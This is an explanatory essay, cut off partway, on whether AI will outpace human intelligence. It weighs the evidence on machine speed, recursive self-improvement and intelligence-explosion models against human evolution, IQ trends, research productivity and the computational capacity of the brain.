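# Will Machine Learning Outpace Human Intelligence? The Evidence For and Against a Speed Advantage

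## What does it mean to say that machines will outpace human intelligence?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from examples and practice, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. Learning systems now translate, write software, prove theorems and do part of the research used to build their successors. The prediction that machines will outpace human thinking is about as old as the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists a version from 1951, when the mathematician Alan Turing thought it probable that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers".

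People who repeat the prediction today may mean any of four things:

1. The speed claim: machines operate faster than brains.
2. The rate claim: the abilities of machines improve faster than the abilities of people.
3. The acceleration claim: the rate at which machines improve is itself rising, because AI helps to improve AI.
4. The endurance claim: this acceleration lasts until machines are far beyond people.

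The speed claim is true of a pocket calculator doing arithmetic, but the other claims are not, because the calculator works faster than any person but never improves. The endurance claim presupposes the acceleration claim, but machines could become very capable without either claim being true. A system that improved at a steady pace for long enough would also end up far beyond human ability.

### How developers make and measure a model

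A current AI system is built around a model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers set these values by training the model. In the first stage of training a language model, software gives the model a piece of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. A later stage, reinforcement learning, works by trial and reward. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes the type of reinforcement learning behind many recent gains in mathematics and programming, in which the model writes attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely.

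Running a model is separate from training it. The model's parameters usually stay fixed while it turns new input into output, so it does not learn in the lasting way a person does unless its developers train it again. Models are easy to copy, however. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Google DeepMind, points out that engineers can duplicate a digital system exactly, including its memory, and start or stop copies as needed.

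Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, which researchers count in arithmetic operations. Developers can get more out of a training run by buying more compute or by finding methods that need less of it. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves. Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company that quadruples its training compute and doubles its algorithmic efficiency has eight times as much effective compute as before.

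Researchers use benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to measure what a model can do. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a benchmark called SWE-bench. In each task, a model receives the code of a real program and a real bug report, and it passes if its fix satisfies the program's own tests. Scores rose from the low single digits to nearly 100% in two years. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when scores get this high, because it can no longer measure improvement.

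### Level, rate and acceleration

Suppose people and two machines take the same test, which has no maximum score. People's scores rise 1% a year, Machine A's score doubles every year, and Machine B's score rises 0.5% a year.

| Year | People | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 200 |
| 1 | 101 | 40 | 201 |
| 2 | 102 | 80 | 202 |
| 3 | 103 | 160 | 203 |

Machine A improves much faster than people throughout, but it is behind them for two years. Machine B is ahead but improves at half the human percentage rate, and people would need about 140 years to catch it. So we can't infer who is improving faster from who is ahead on a task, or vice versa.

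The table also shows that which side improves faster can depend on how improvement is measured. People improve twice as fast as Machine B in percentage terms, but both gain one point a year. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds the same ambiguity in real measurements of AI. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, which is the logarithm of a player's underlying strength. A program that gains 100 Elo points every year improves linearly on that scale, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent multiply by about 1.8 every year, which is exponential growth. The choice of scale doesn't change who is ahead or in which year one side passes the other, as long as the scale keeps the scores in order. Statements about rates depend more on the scale, and statements about acceleration depend on it even more, since the same history can speed up on one scale and slow down on another.

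Exponential growth means growth by the same percentage in every period, so the doubling time is constant. It can be slow or fast. The people in the table grow exponentially with a doubling time of about 70 years, and Machine A with a doubling time of one year. Neither accelerates in the sense of the acceleration claim, because their percentage growth rates don't rise.

In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage rate rises and the doubling times shrink. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, which would take a score of 100 to 110, then 132, then about 172. A common model of the possibilities is the equation dA/dt = kA^p, where A is the level of ability, dA/dt is its rate of change, k is a constant and p expresses how strongly ability feeds back into further progress. If p equals 1, growth is exponential. If p is less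 than 1, the percentage rate falls over time. If p is greater than 1, the curve steepens until it becomes vertical at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

Many discussions assume that any growth faster than exponential would become infinite by some date. Ord shows that this depends on the equation used. If the growth rate rises from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on forever, growth keeps speeding up, but the total is finite at every moment. Real growth also meets limits. Genewein and colleagues expect friction to lower growth rates long before any singularity, producing an S-shaped curve.

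### Where the claims come from

The mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and ultraintelligent machines to design its successors. In a passage that Vinge (1993) quotes at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Good argues that an ultraintelligent machine could far surpass any person in every intellectual activity, including the design of machines. It could therefore design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". This argument combines the acceleration claim and the endurance claim, and critics have disputed the premises that connect them. Good also thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel",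 performing a great many operations at once, even though he granted computers a pulse rate perhaps a million times that of the brain (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

Twenty years later, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff quantified the feedback in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He started from the observation that the cost of computing halved about every four years. He assumed that this pace was proportional to the number of computer scientists, and that money could buy machines able to do a computer scientist's work. Once the artificial researchers matched the human ones in number, "the halving time itself will halve", from four years to two. As computing became cheaper, the same money would buy more artificial researchers, who would shorten the halving time again.

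Solomonoff wrote this as two equations, in which c is the size of the research community, human and artificial together, x is the computing power a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending. In the first, dc/dt = Rx, the community grows at a rate equal to spending times computing power per dollar. In the second, d(ln x)/dt = ac, the percentage growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the size of the community. With a at about 0.17, the cost of computing halves every four years for a community of the original size. If spending at the initial prices adds the equivalent of a tenth of the human community each year, c reaches infinity after about 11 years. With ten times the spending, it does so in under five.

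Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations fail near that point, and instead expected growth by a factor of at least 100 over the 11 years. He also assumed that each doubling of computing power takes no more research than the last, but Ord notes that sustaining hardware progress has taken more and more labour.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought the idea to a wider audience. He argued that intelligence above the human level would drive faster progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He used "singularity" to mean the point beyond which existing ways of understanding the future fail, a looser sense than the mathematical one. He also distinguished the speed of a mind from its quality. A mind of human quality running very fast would have only "weak superhumanity", while "strong superhumanity"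 would be a better kind of mind. He suggested that speed alone might never produce the strong form, asking, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

In December 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking said in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* that a full AI would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", and that humans, "limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete". In the Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*, he said that computers double their speed and memory every 18 months, while the genetic improvement of people would take about 18 years to show any benefit. These figures are not directly comparable, because doubling a machine's speed and memory need not double what it can do. Genetic change is also the slowest way for people to improve, since education, science and tools can change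 what they accomplish within one lifetime.

### Three terms with several meanings

Good's feedback process is now called recursive self-improvement, a term that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) criticizes writers for using inconsistently. The broadest definition covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include most technologies in history. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the term to AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research. Anthropic, whose research agenda Axios was describing, reserves it in *When AI builds itself* for a system that designs and develops its successor entirely on its own, and adds that no such system exists yet. Whether recursive self-improvement has already begun therefore depends on which of these definitions is used. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026)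 cites another definition, from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, which requires the improvement to increase the system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on a task.

Here, recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help make more capable AI systems, which then contribute more. People may still do much of the work. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also stresses, no single program has to rewrite its own code. The loop can include human researchers, AI agents, automated tests and data centres. Salvaggio, a critic of the idea, asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to; under this definition, it refers to the whole research operation.

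Self-sustaining acceleration, a term Cunningham and colleagues introduced to avoid the confusion, is a stronger condition than recursive self-improvement. It means that AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in compute or human staff. Suppose a company froze both while its AI systems kept improving the methods they use to build their successors. If progress slowed, the company would have recursive self-improvement without self-sustaining acceleration.

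Definitions of an intelligence explosion differ even more. Cunningham and colleagues define it as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, a mathematical singularity. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, gave the 25 researchers they interviewed a milder definition, exponential growth that needs no human intervention past a certain point. But their definition also has each generation of AI build the next one "faster and better than the last time", which would normally make growth faster than exponential. Here, an intelligence explosion means an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. By this definition, an explosion may stop at some ceiling, and self-sustaining acceleration could be too gradual to produce one.

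### What evidence would bear on each claim

The relevant test of the speed claim is to time a person and a machine on the same task, to the same standard of quality. Comparing how fast each one runs internally is a poor substitute. Genewein and colleagues note that a language model can take in several books within seconds, but a system that reads that fast may still take longer than a person to solve a problem if it needs many failed attempts. A thousand copies working in parallel also differ from one machine working a thousand times faster, because copies cannot shorten a chain of steps in which each step must wait for the previous one.

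Testing the rate claim requires measuring machines and humans repeatedly, on one scale, over the same years. Saturated benchmarks cannot provide those measurements, and Salvaggio objects that all benchmarks are limited to the kinds of problem that fit on a test. The comparison also needs a definition of the human side, because an unaided individual changes slowly, an individual with current tools changes faster, and the scientific community may change at a different rate. Genewein and colleagues observe that better technology makes people more capable, so the human standard changes, and AI is now one of the technologies changing it.

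Evidence for acceleration has to show both that progress has sped up and that AI's help is the reason. Progress would also speed up if companies spent more on compute and staff. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that AI's growing role in research does not by itself demonstrate a sustained loop. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask AI companies to publish how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside their laboratories, how they divide research spending among people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Even those figures would only indirectly show whether acceleration is self-sustaining. Compute has grown throughout the period in question, so researchers have to use a model to estimate what would have happened if it had stayed constant.

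The endurance claim is about the future, so a record of rapid progress cannot prove it. Ord shows that returns over a finite period never settle whether growth will lead to a singularity. Evidence about the limits of progress can help, namely how much better chips and neural networks can get, whether the data exist to train the missing skills, and how short a round of improvement can become. "Far beyond people" also needs a threshold. Genewein and colleagues suggest a demanding one, a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and does so in at most a tenth of the time.

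A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Even an infinite time horizon might not meet that threshold. Ord points out that it would mean only that the system never fails at the kinds of task in the test, and that the system could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

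## How fast does human intelligence improve?

Testing the claim that machines improve faster than people requires a rate of improvement for people. There are several, because human abilities change through processes that run at very different speeds. Natural selection takes thousands of years to produce a noticeable change. Average scores on intelligence tests can move by several points within a generation. Accumulated knowledge can change what people accomplish even faster. For decades, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, though their brains were much the same as their grandparents'.

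### Biological evolution

Skulls provide the longest record. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined 14 earlier studies into one series of 233 fossils from the broad lineage leading to modern humans. Over 3.2 million years, brain volume doubled about every 1.7 million years on average, growing by roughly 0.001% per generation.

Gingerich finds that brain growth was uneven. There was little net change until 2 million years ago, then brains grew for half a million years and stopped until about 700,000 years ago. They grew again until about 10,000 years ago and have since shrunk slightly. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, dispute the idea of short bursts between long standstills. After allowing for body size, they find that brains grew gradually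 within each species, and faster in the later species. They consider this consistent with a feedback loop between brain size and social life, culture, technology or language. If they are right, something like the acceleration claim was once true of human evolution, on a scale of hundreds of thousands of years.

Brain volume is only a rough guide to ability, however. *Homo floresiensis*, a small human species that lived in Indonesia until about 50,000 years ago, made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. Its brain was less than a third the size of a modern human's.

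Geneticists study more recent evolution with polygenic scores, which add up many genetic variants in a person's DNA, each weighted by how strongly it predicts a trait in people living today. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) reports such scores for 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East. The average score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations in 10,000 years, mostly before 2,000 years ago. The score for brain volume showed no sign of selection.

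This does not mean that people became 0.74 standard deviations more intelligent. The score captures only part of the genetic influence on test results, and nobody took tests in societies without writing. Akbari and colleagues point out that the variants in the score overlap heavily with variants that lower the risk of diabetes, so selection may have favoured them for reasons unrelated to thinking.

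In Iceland, by contrast, the average polygenic score for years of education has recently fallen. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, studied this score in 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. People with high scores tend to live longer, so the oldest people in the sample, as survivors, had unusually high scores for their generation, and comparing them with younger people would have exaggerated any decline. Kong and colleagues therefore made one estimate from people born since 1940 and another from how many children people had and when. For each standard deviation increase in the score, women had 0.084 fewer children on average and had their first about seven months later. Both methods gave a decline of about 0.01 standard deviations a decade.

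Kong and colleagues converted this decline into IQ points using data from 1,577 Icelanders who had taken an intelligence test. Each standard deviation of the score was associated with 3.8 IQ points, so the decline corresponds to about 0.04 points a decade. But the score explains less than 4% of the variation in education. If the unmeasured genetic influences behave like the measured ones, the true figure would be about 0.3 points a decade, or three points in a century. The decline might not last that long, since Kong and colleagues stress that the size and direction of the effect depend on social conditions.

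Whether the genetic trend is up or down, it is too slow to matter in a comparison with machines that change from year to year. Hawking's contrast between computers and biological evolution was correct but limited.

### Test scores

Intelligence tests have recorded much faster change. Test publishers set the average score of a representative sample at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, and they reset the scale whenever they revise a test. A general improvement therefore shows up only when researchers give people an old test or compare results on an unchanged one. The political scientist James Flynn did the first systematic work of this kind in the 1980s, and the rise in scores became known as the Flynn effect.

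*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) pooled 271 samples covering almost four million people from 31 countries. IQ scores rose by 2.8 points a decade between 1909 and 2013, or nearly 30 points in all. This rise was about nine times as fast as the largest genetic decline that Kong and colleagues estimated.

The pace varied by period and by type of test. Scores rose by less than one point a decade in the early twentieth century, by about seven in the 1920s and early 1930s, and by 2.3 after the mid-1970s. Gains averaged 4.1 points a decade on tests of fluid intelligence, which ask people to reason about unfamiliar problems such as completing a series. Gains on tests of crystallized intelligence, which depend on knowledge such as vocabulary, averaged 2.1 points and almost stopped after 1987.

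Schooling explains part of the rise. Science Norway's *Our IQ is steadily declining* cites a summary of earlier studies in which each additional year of school added one to five IQ points. Pietschnig and Voracek doubt that schooling explains the whole rise, because the largest gains came on the reasoning tests that depend least on what schools teach. Better nutrition, less disease and more willingness to guess on multiple-choice questions may also have contributed. Exposure to screens and modern gadgets is a less likely cause, since children in rural Kenya gained about 1.8 points a year between 1984 and 1998 with little access to either.

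The rise has since reversed in several countries. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men, cites a review that found declines in seven European countries and a synthesis that found them in 13 countries worldwide. Norway has some of the best data, because nearly all young men there took the same test for military service. According to Reason's *People Are Getting Dumber*, their average score rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989.

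Some researchers blamed the decline on fertility. If less able parents have more children, the average could fall even though no family's children do worse than before. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, tested this by comparing brothers. Full brothers inherit their genes from the same two parents, and younger brothers don't tend to inherit better or worse ones than older brothers. A decline caused by a changing mix of families would therefore appear between families but not between brothers.

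Comparisons between brothers need adjusting because younger brothers usually score a little lower than older ones whatever the year, and the brother of a very high scorer will usually be closer to the average. More men also had no score towards the end of the period. Bratsberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, explains that these men tended to have low-scoring brothers, which made the raw decline look too small. After adjustment, the trends within and between families closely matched. Scores rose by 0.20 points a year within families and 0.18 between them up to 1975, then fell by 0.33 and 0.34. Something in the environment had changed, although the data could not show what. The fall was about ten times as fast as even the extrapolated genetic decline in Iceland, which also points to an environmental cause.

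The American evidence is mixed. *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample* (Dworak, Revelle and Condon, 2023) analysed the results of 394,378 adults who took a free online test between 2006 and 2018. Overall scores fell, as did scores on visual patterns and on letter and number series, but scores on mentally rotating three-dimensional objects rose. The decline was steepest among people aged 18 to 22, Science Norway reports. But the participants were volunteers, and the kind of people who take an online test may have changed over those 12 years in ways that adjusting for age, sex and education does not capture. A 2018 review by Flynn and the psychologist Michael Shayer, described in Reason, found American scores still rising by about three points a decade between 1989 and 2014.

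### Are higher scores higher intelligence?

The average American of 1900 would have had an IQ of about 70 by the standards of 2000, low enough for a diagnosis of mild intellectual disability. Most Americans in 1900 plainly weren't disabled, so a point of IQ can't mean the same thing across a century as it does between two people tested in the same year.

Psychologists often ask whether g, or general mental ability, has risen. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and g is the common factor that accounts for this. If g had risen, scores should have improved most on the tests that measure it best. Pietschnig and Voracek found that scores improved least on those tests. But their result depends on treating knowledge tests as the best measures of g and reasoning tests as the worst, and many psychologists would rank them the other way round. *To g or Not to g?*,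 which followed children tested between 1957 and 1999, also found that gains on individual subtests did not closely match how well each one measures g.

Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, checked whether the Norwegian army's test, unchanged since 1954, still measures the same thing in the same way. The test has sections on figure patterns, word similarities and mathematics. Nordmo and colleagues conclude that neither the rise nor the fall in scores reflects a change in general ability. The fall comes mainly from the word and mathematics sections, and there are mundane explanations for both. Some of the words were common in the 1950s and are rare now, and young people who have always had a calculator get less practice at arithmetic.

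Reading better or reasoning more easily about abstract patterns is useful, whether or not the improvement counts as a gain in g. The evidence supports the more limited conclusion that particular skills can improve across a whole population within decades, at up to about a quarter of a standard deviation per decade on average, and can decline when people stop practicing them at school and work.

### Accumulated knowledge

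Most of the difference between what people could do in 1900 and can do now has little to do with test scores. In *The Cultural Origins of Human Cognition* (1999), the psychologist Michael Tomasello argued that biological evolution has not had time to produce human skills one by one in the roughly six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, and that only cultural transmission works fast enough. He compares it to a ratchet: people learn a technique from others, improve it, and pass on the improved version, so later generations rarely have to start again.

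*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) supports the idea that social learning is the distinctive human strength. The researchers gave the same tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but far better when they could learn a solution by watching someone else.

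The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), illustrates how much an individual depends on inherited knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior while eating plenty of nardoo, a fern that local people had lived on for generations. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the explorers did not know all the steps for preparing it safely. Henrich calls a connected population a collective brain, and argues that its size and the contacts between its members largely determine how much know-how it can build up and keep.

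Writing lets knowledge outlast the people who discovered it, and schools teach in a few years what took centuries to work out. Specialization allows a society to know much more than any of its members can. Universities, companies and scientific journals coordinate the specialists. All of this can improve without any change in the brain, so the scientific community is harder for machines to outpace than an individual.

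Its progress has become more expensive, though. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it takes to keep a technology improving. They start from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

They estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, so the figure also covers equipment and other costs. Research productivity is then the growth per researcher.

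The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a roughly constant growth rate of about 35% a year. The research effort behind that growth rose 18-fold between the early 1970s and 2014, so research productivity fell by nearly 7% a year. Yields of maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled after 1960, while research productivity for these crops fell by about 5% a year. The number of new drugs approved per unit of research effort fell by about four-fifths between 1970 and 2015.

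Bloom and colleagues also measured research productivity across the whole American economy, including new fields, because research in any single field may become less productive while scientists move to more promising ones. Economy-wide research productivity has halved about every 13 years since the 1930s, so steady growth has required research effort to double in the same time.

These figures do not show that modern researchers are less able or that they discover less in absolute terms. Bloom and colleagues count every doubling of chip density equally, although a doubling added a few thousand transistors in 1971 and adds billions today. On a different scale, the decline would look smaller or vanish, but theirs is the relevant one for measuring what it takes to sustain exponential growth. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones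 offered one reason why this growth takes more and more research effort. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers must study for longer or specialize more narrowly before they reach the frontier. Consistent with this, inventors make their first inventions later and work in larger teams than they used to.

The findings also undermine Solomonoff's assumption that each halving in the cost of computing takes no more research than the one before, and models of AI progress now have to include some form of diminishing returns. The same findings mean that human knowledge has kept growing at a steady rate largely because societies kept adding researchers. Research effort cannot grow faster than the population forever unless machines do some of the research.

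### Deliberate enhancement

People could also try to raise their abilities directly, but existing drugs do little. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (2020), a review of trials by Roberts, Jones and colleagues, found average improvements of 0.12 standard deviations for modafinil and 0.21 for methylphenidate, and no clear benefit from amphetamine. These are effects of taking the drug before a test, and they do not build up from year to year as knowledge does.

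Genetic selection could produce larger gains. In embryo selection, a clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilization, reads their DNA and implants the one with the best polygenic score. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimated the largest possible gains, assuming that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing one embryo in ten would add about 11.5 points.

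| Selection | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |

Returns diminish quickly, and the estimates require much better genetic prediction than the Icelandic study had. Full siblings' polygenic scores vary only about 0.7 times as much as those of the general population. One standard deviation on the score that Kong and colleagues used corresponds to 3.8 IQ points, so picking the best of ten embryos would add about four points. That estimate is probably too high, because part of the score's link with IQ comes from the homes that high-scoring parents provide, which all of a couple's embryos would share.

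Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeating the selection over several generations in the laboratory. Scientists would grow eggs and sperm from the stem cells of selected embryos, combine them into new embryos and select again. Five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos might raise IQ by up to 65 points, and ten rounds by up to 130. Nobody could make human eggs and sperm this way when Shulman and Bostrom wrote, and IQ has no clear meaning so far above the range of living people.

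Every version faces the same delay. A child conceived through embryo selection in 2027 would finish a doctorate in the mid-2050s, and only then could that child help to improve the method. The effect on average IQ would also depend on how many parents took part. If a tenth of births used one-in-ten selection, the average for that generation would rise by little more than one point, even at Shulman and Bostrom's full estimate. A few hundred exceptionally able scientists could matter far more to research than this small rise in the average, but they would still arrive decades later.

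### People who use AI

These figures describe people who had books, schools, computers and one another, but mostly not AI, and that baseline is disappearing. When a mathematician proves a theorem with an AI model's help, the result adds to human knowledge and is also evidence of what the model can do. If research productivity in some field now stops falling, economists will have to work out how much of the change is due to the researchers and how much to their software.

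AI may also change what people can do without it, possibly for the worse. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* cites research that attributes the drop in Norwegian conscripts' arithmetic scores partly to reliance on digital tools, although conscripts with calculators get more sums right than their grandfathers did on paper. People who rely on AI for writing or programming could likewise become worse at it alone and still produce better work. When the people being compared with machines use AI themselves, faster machine progress also raises their scores, so those scores are no longer an independent benchmark.

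## Do machines think and learn faster than people?

The claim that machines operate faster than brains is the easiest of the four claims to support with a number, because electronic parts switch millions of times faster than nerve cells. It is harder to establish how much faster a machine finishes intellectual work. For learning, the answer depends on whether we count hours or examples. A model trains in months, but it needs far more text than a child does.

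### Neurons and chips

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the physical speeds of brains and computers in *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the passage. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, while processors that communicate optically can send them at the speed of light, 2.5 million times as fast.

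Signal speed also limits size. For any two parts of a brain to exchange a message and a reply within a hundredth of a second, the brain has to be smaller than about 0.11 cubic metres. An electronic system could meet the same requirement at the size of a dwarf planet.

Because neurons are slow, anything the brain does in under a second can involve at most about a hundred steps in sequence. People can still recognize a face in that time because many neurons work at once. Bostrom therefore expects machines to have their largest advantage in work with many steps that each depend on the result of the one before.

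Some writers infer the speed of thought from the speed of the parts. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts transistors that switch billions of times a second with neurons that fire a hundred times a second. It allows for a machine needing a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one neural operation. Even at one billion switches a second, that machine would be 10,000 times faster. But this figure compares one transistor with one neuron, whereas a brain has nearly 100 billion neurons working simultaneously, and a machine has to divide its operations among all the work those neurons do.

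A chip's clock rate is a poor measure of how quickly a language model can think. Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 model performed 100 to 600 billion arithmetic operations for every token it produced. A processor that did one operation per cycle, at two billion cycles a second, would take between 50 seconds and five minutes per token. Real systems write faster than people only because their chips also do an enormous number of operations in parallel.

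Timing people and machines on the same task is more informative than comparing how fast they write, because fast writing doesn't guarantee a fast solution. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 typically generated between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that would take a person an hour. At an illustrative speed of 100 tokens a second, that would take between 17 minutes and nearly three hours.

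*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared AI agents with human experts on the same AI research problems, with the same amount of time. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents quickly found a decent solution and then improved it slowly.

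Newer systems stay productive for longer. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the best ones now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days. Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which AI translated a program of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks, or more than 35,000 lines a day.

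### How much computation does a brain do?

Total calculation per second is a better physical comparison than clock speed. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating how much computation would be enough to do what a brain does.

Carlsmith's preferred method is to count signals between neurons. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections that carry these signals. Neurons fire far less often than Bostrom's peak rate, perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. Multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce each signal's effect, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

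Another method starts from software that already does part of the brain's job. An image-recognition network working at human speed uses about 10^10 operations a second. Carlsmith guessed what share of the brain does comparable work and how much the network would have to improve, which gave a range of 10^13 to 3×10^17 operations a second for the whole brain. The agreement between the methods is only mildly reassuring, because Carlsmith calls the guesses behind this range "very made-up".

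Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and puts the chance that it would take more than 10^21 at under 10%. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second at the low precision common in AI. A single chip may therefore already match a brain in raw arithmetic, although nobody knows the brain's equivalent speed to within a factor of 100. Carlsmith stresses that a machine also needs enough memory, fast movement of data and, above all, the right software. Training that software takes far more calculation than running it.

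### Ten bits a second

A brain may do 10^15 operations a second, but Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits of information a second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Their first example is a fast typist, who copies 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives the typist a rate of about 10 bits a second. Typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random characters, so finger speed is not what limits them. Tests of memory give similar figures. A pack of cards has about 2^226 possible orders, and the record holder in 2018 memorized one in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits a second. Professional players of the video game StarCraft manage about 10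 bits a second. Speech and reading are somewhat faster, at roughly 30 to 45 bits a second.

The senses, by contrast, take in about a billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister have no explanation for this hundred-millionfold reduction, but they link it to the fact that people pursue one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another.

Neuroscientists have mostly objected to the scope of the claim. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates. He and J. Andrew Pruszynski argue in a published comment, summarized in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), that controlling movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous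 system and carries most of a person's information. If so, 10 bits a second describes deliberate thought and not the brain as a whole. Deliberate thought matters most for a comparison with language models, and the figure may be too high for some of it. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) measured how accurately people responded as information came faster, and put the capacity for selecting and prioritizing information at only 3 to 4 bits a second.

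A person can do a lot of thinking and still have a low rate of output. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the measure counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task. A chess player who chooses among 30 legal moves conveys at most five bits, whether the choice took a second or an hour. The 10-bit figure is therefore compatible with Carlsmith's 10^15 operations. It measures how fast people can communicate and act on their decisions, not how good those decisions are.

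Machines are clearly ahead on this measure. A model that writes 100 tokens a second, at about four characters per token and one bit per character, produces about 400 bits a second, 40 times the typist's rate. People probably cannot close the gap with brain implants. Zheng and Meister predict that an implant would also carry about 10 bits a second, because the bottleneck is thought, not the connection to the computer.

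### What copying adds

Some of the machines' advantages don't depend on clock speed. It takes about 25 years to raise and educate a research scientist, and every new scientist has to start from the beginning. Once developers have trained a model, they can run as many copies of it as their chips allow.

Copies of a model can also learn directly from one another's experience, and large training runs already depend on this. Groups of chips hold identical copies, and each copy processes a different part of the training data. The system works out how each copy's parameters should change, averages the changes and applies the result to every copy, so each one learns from text that only the others have processed.

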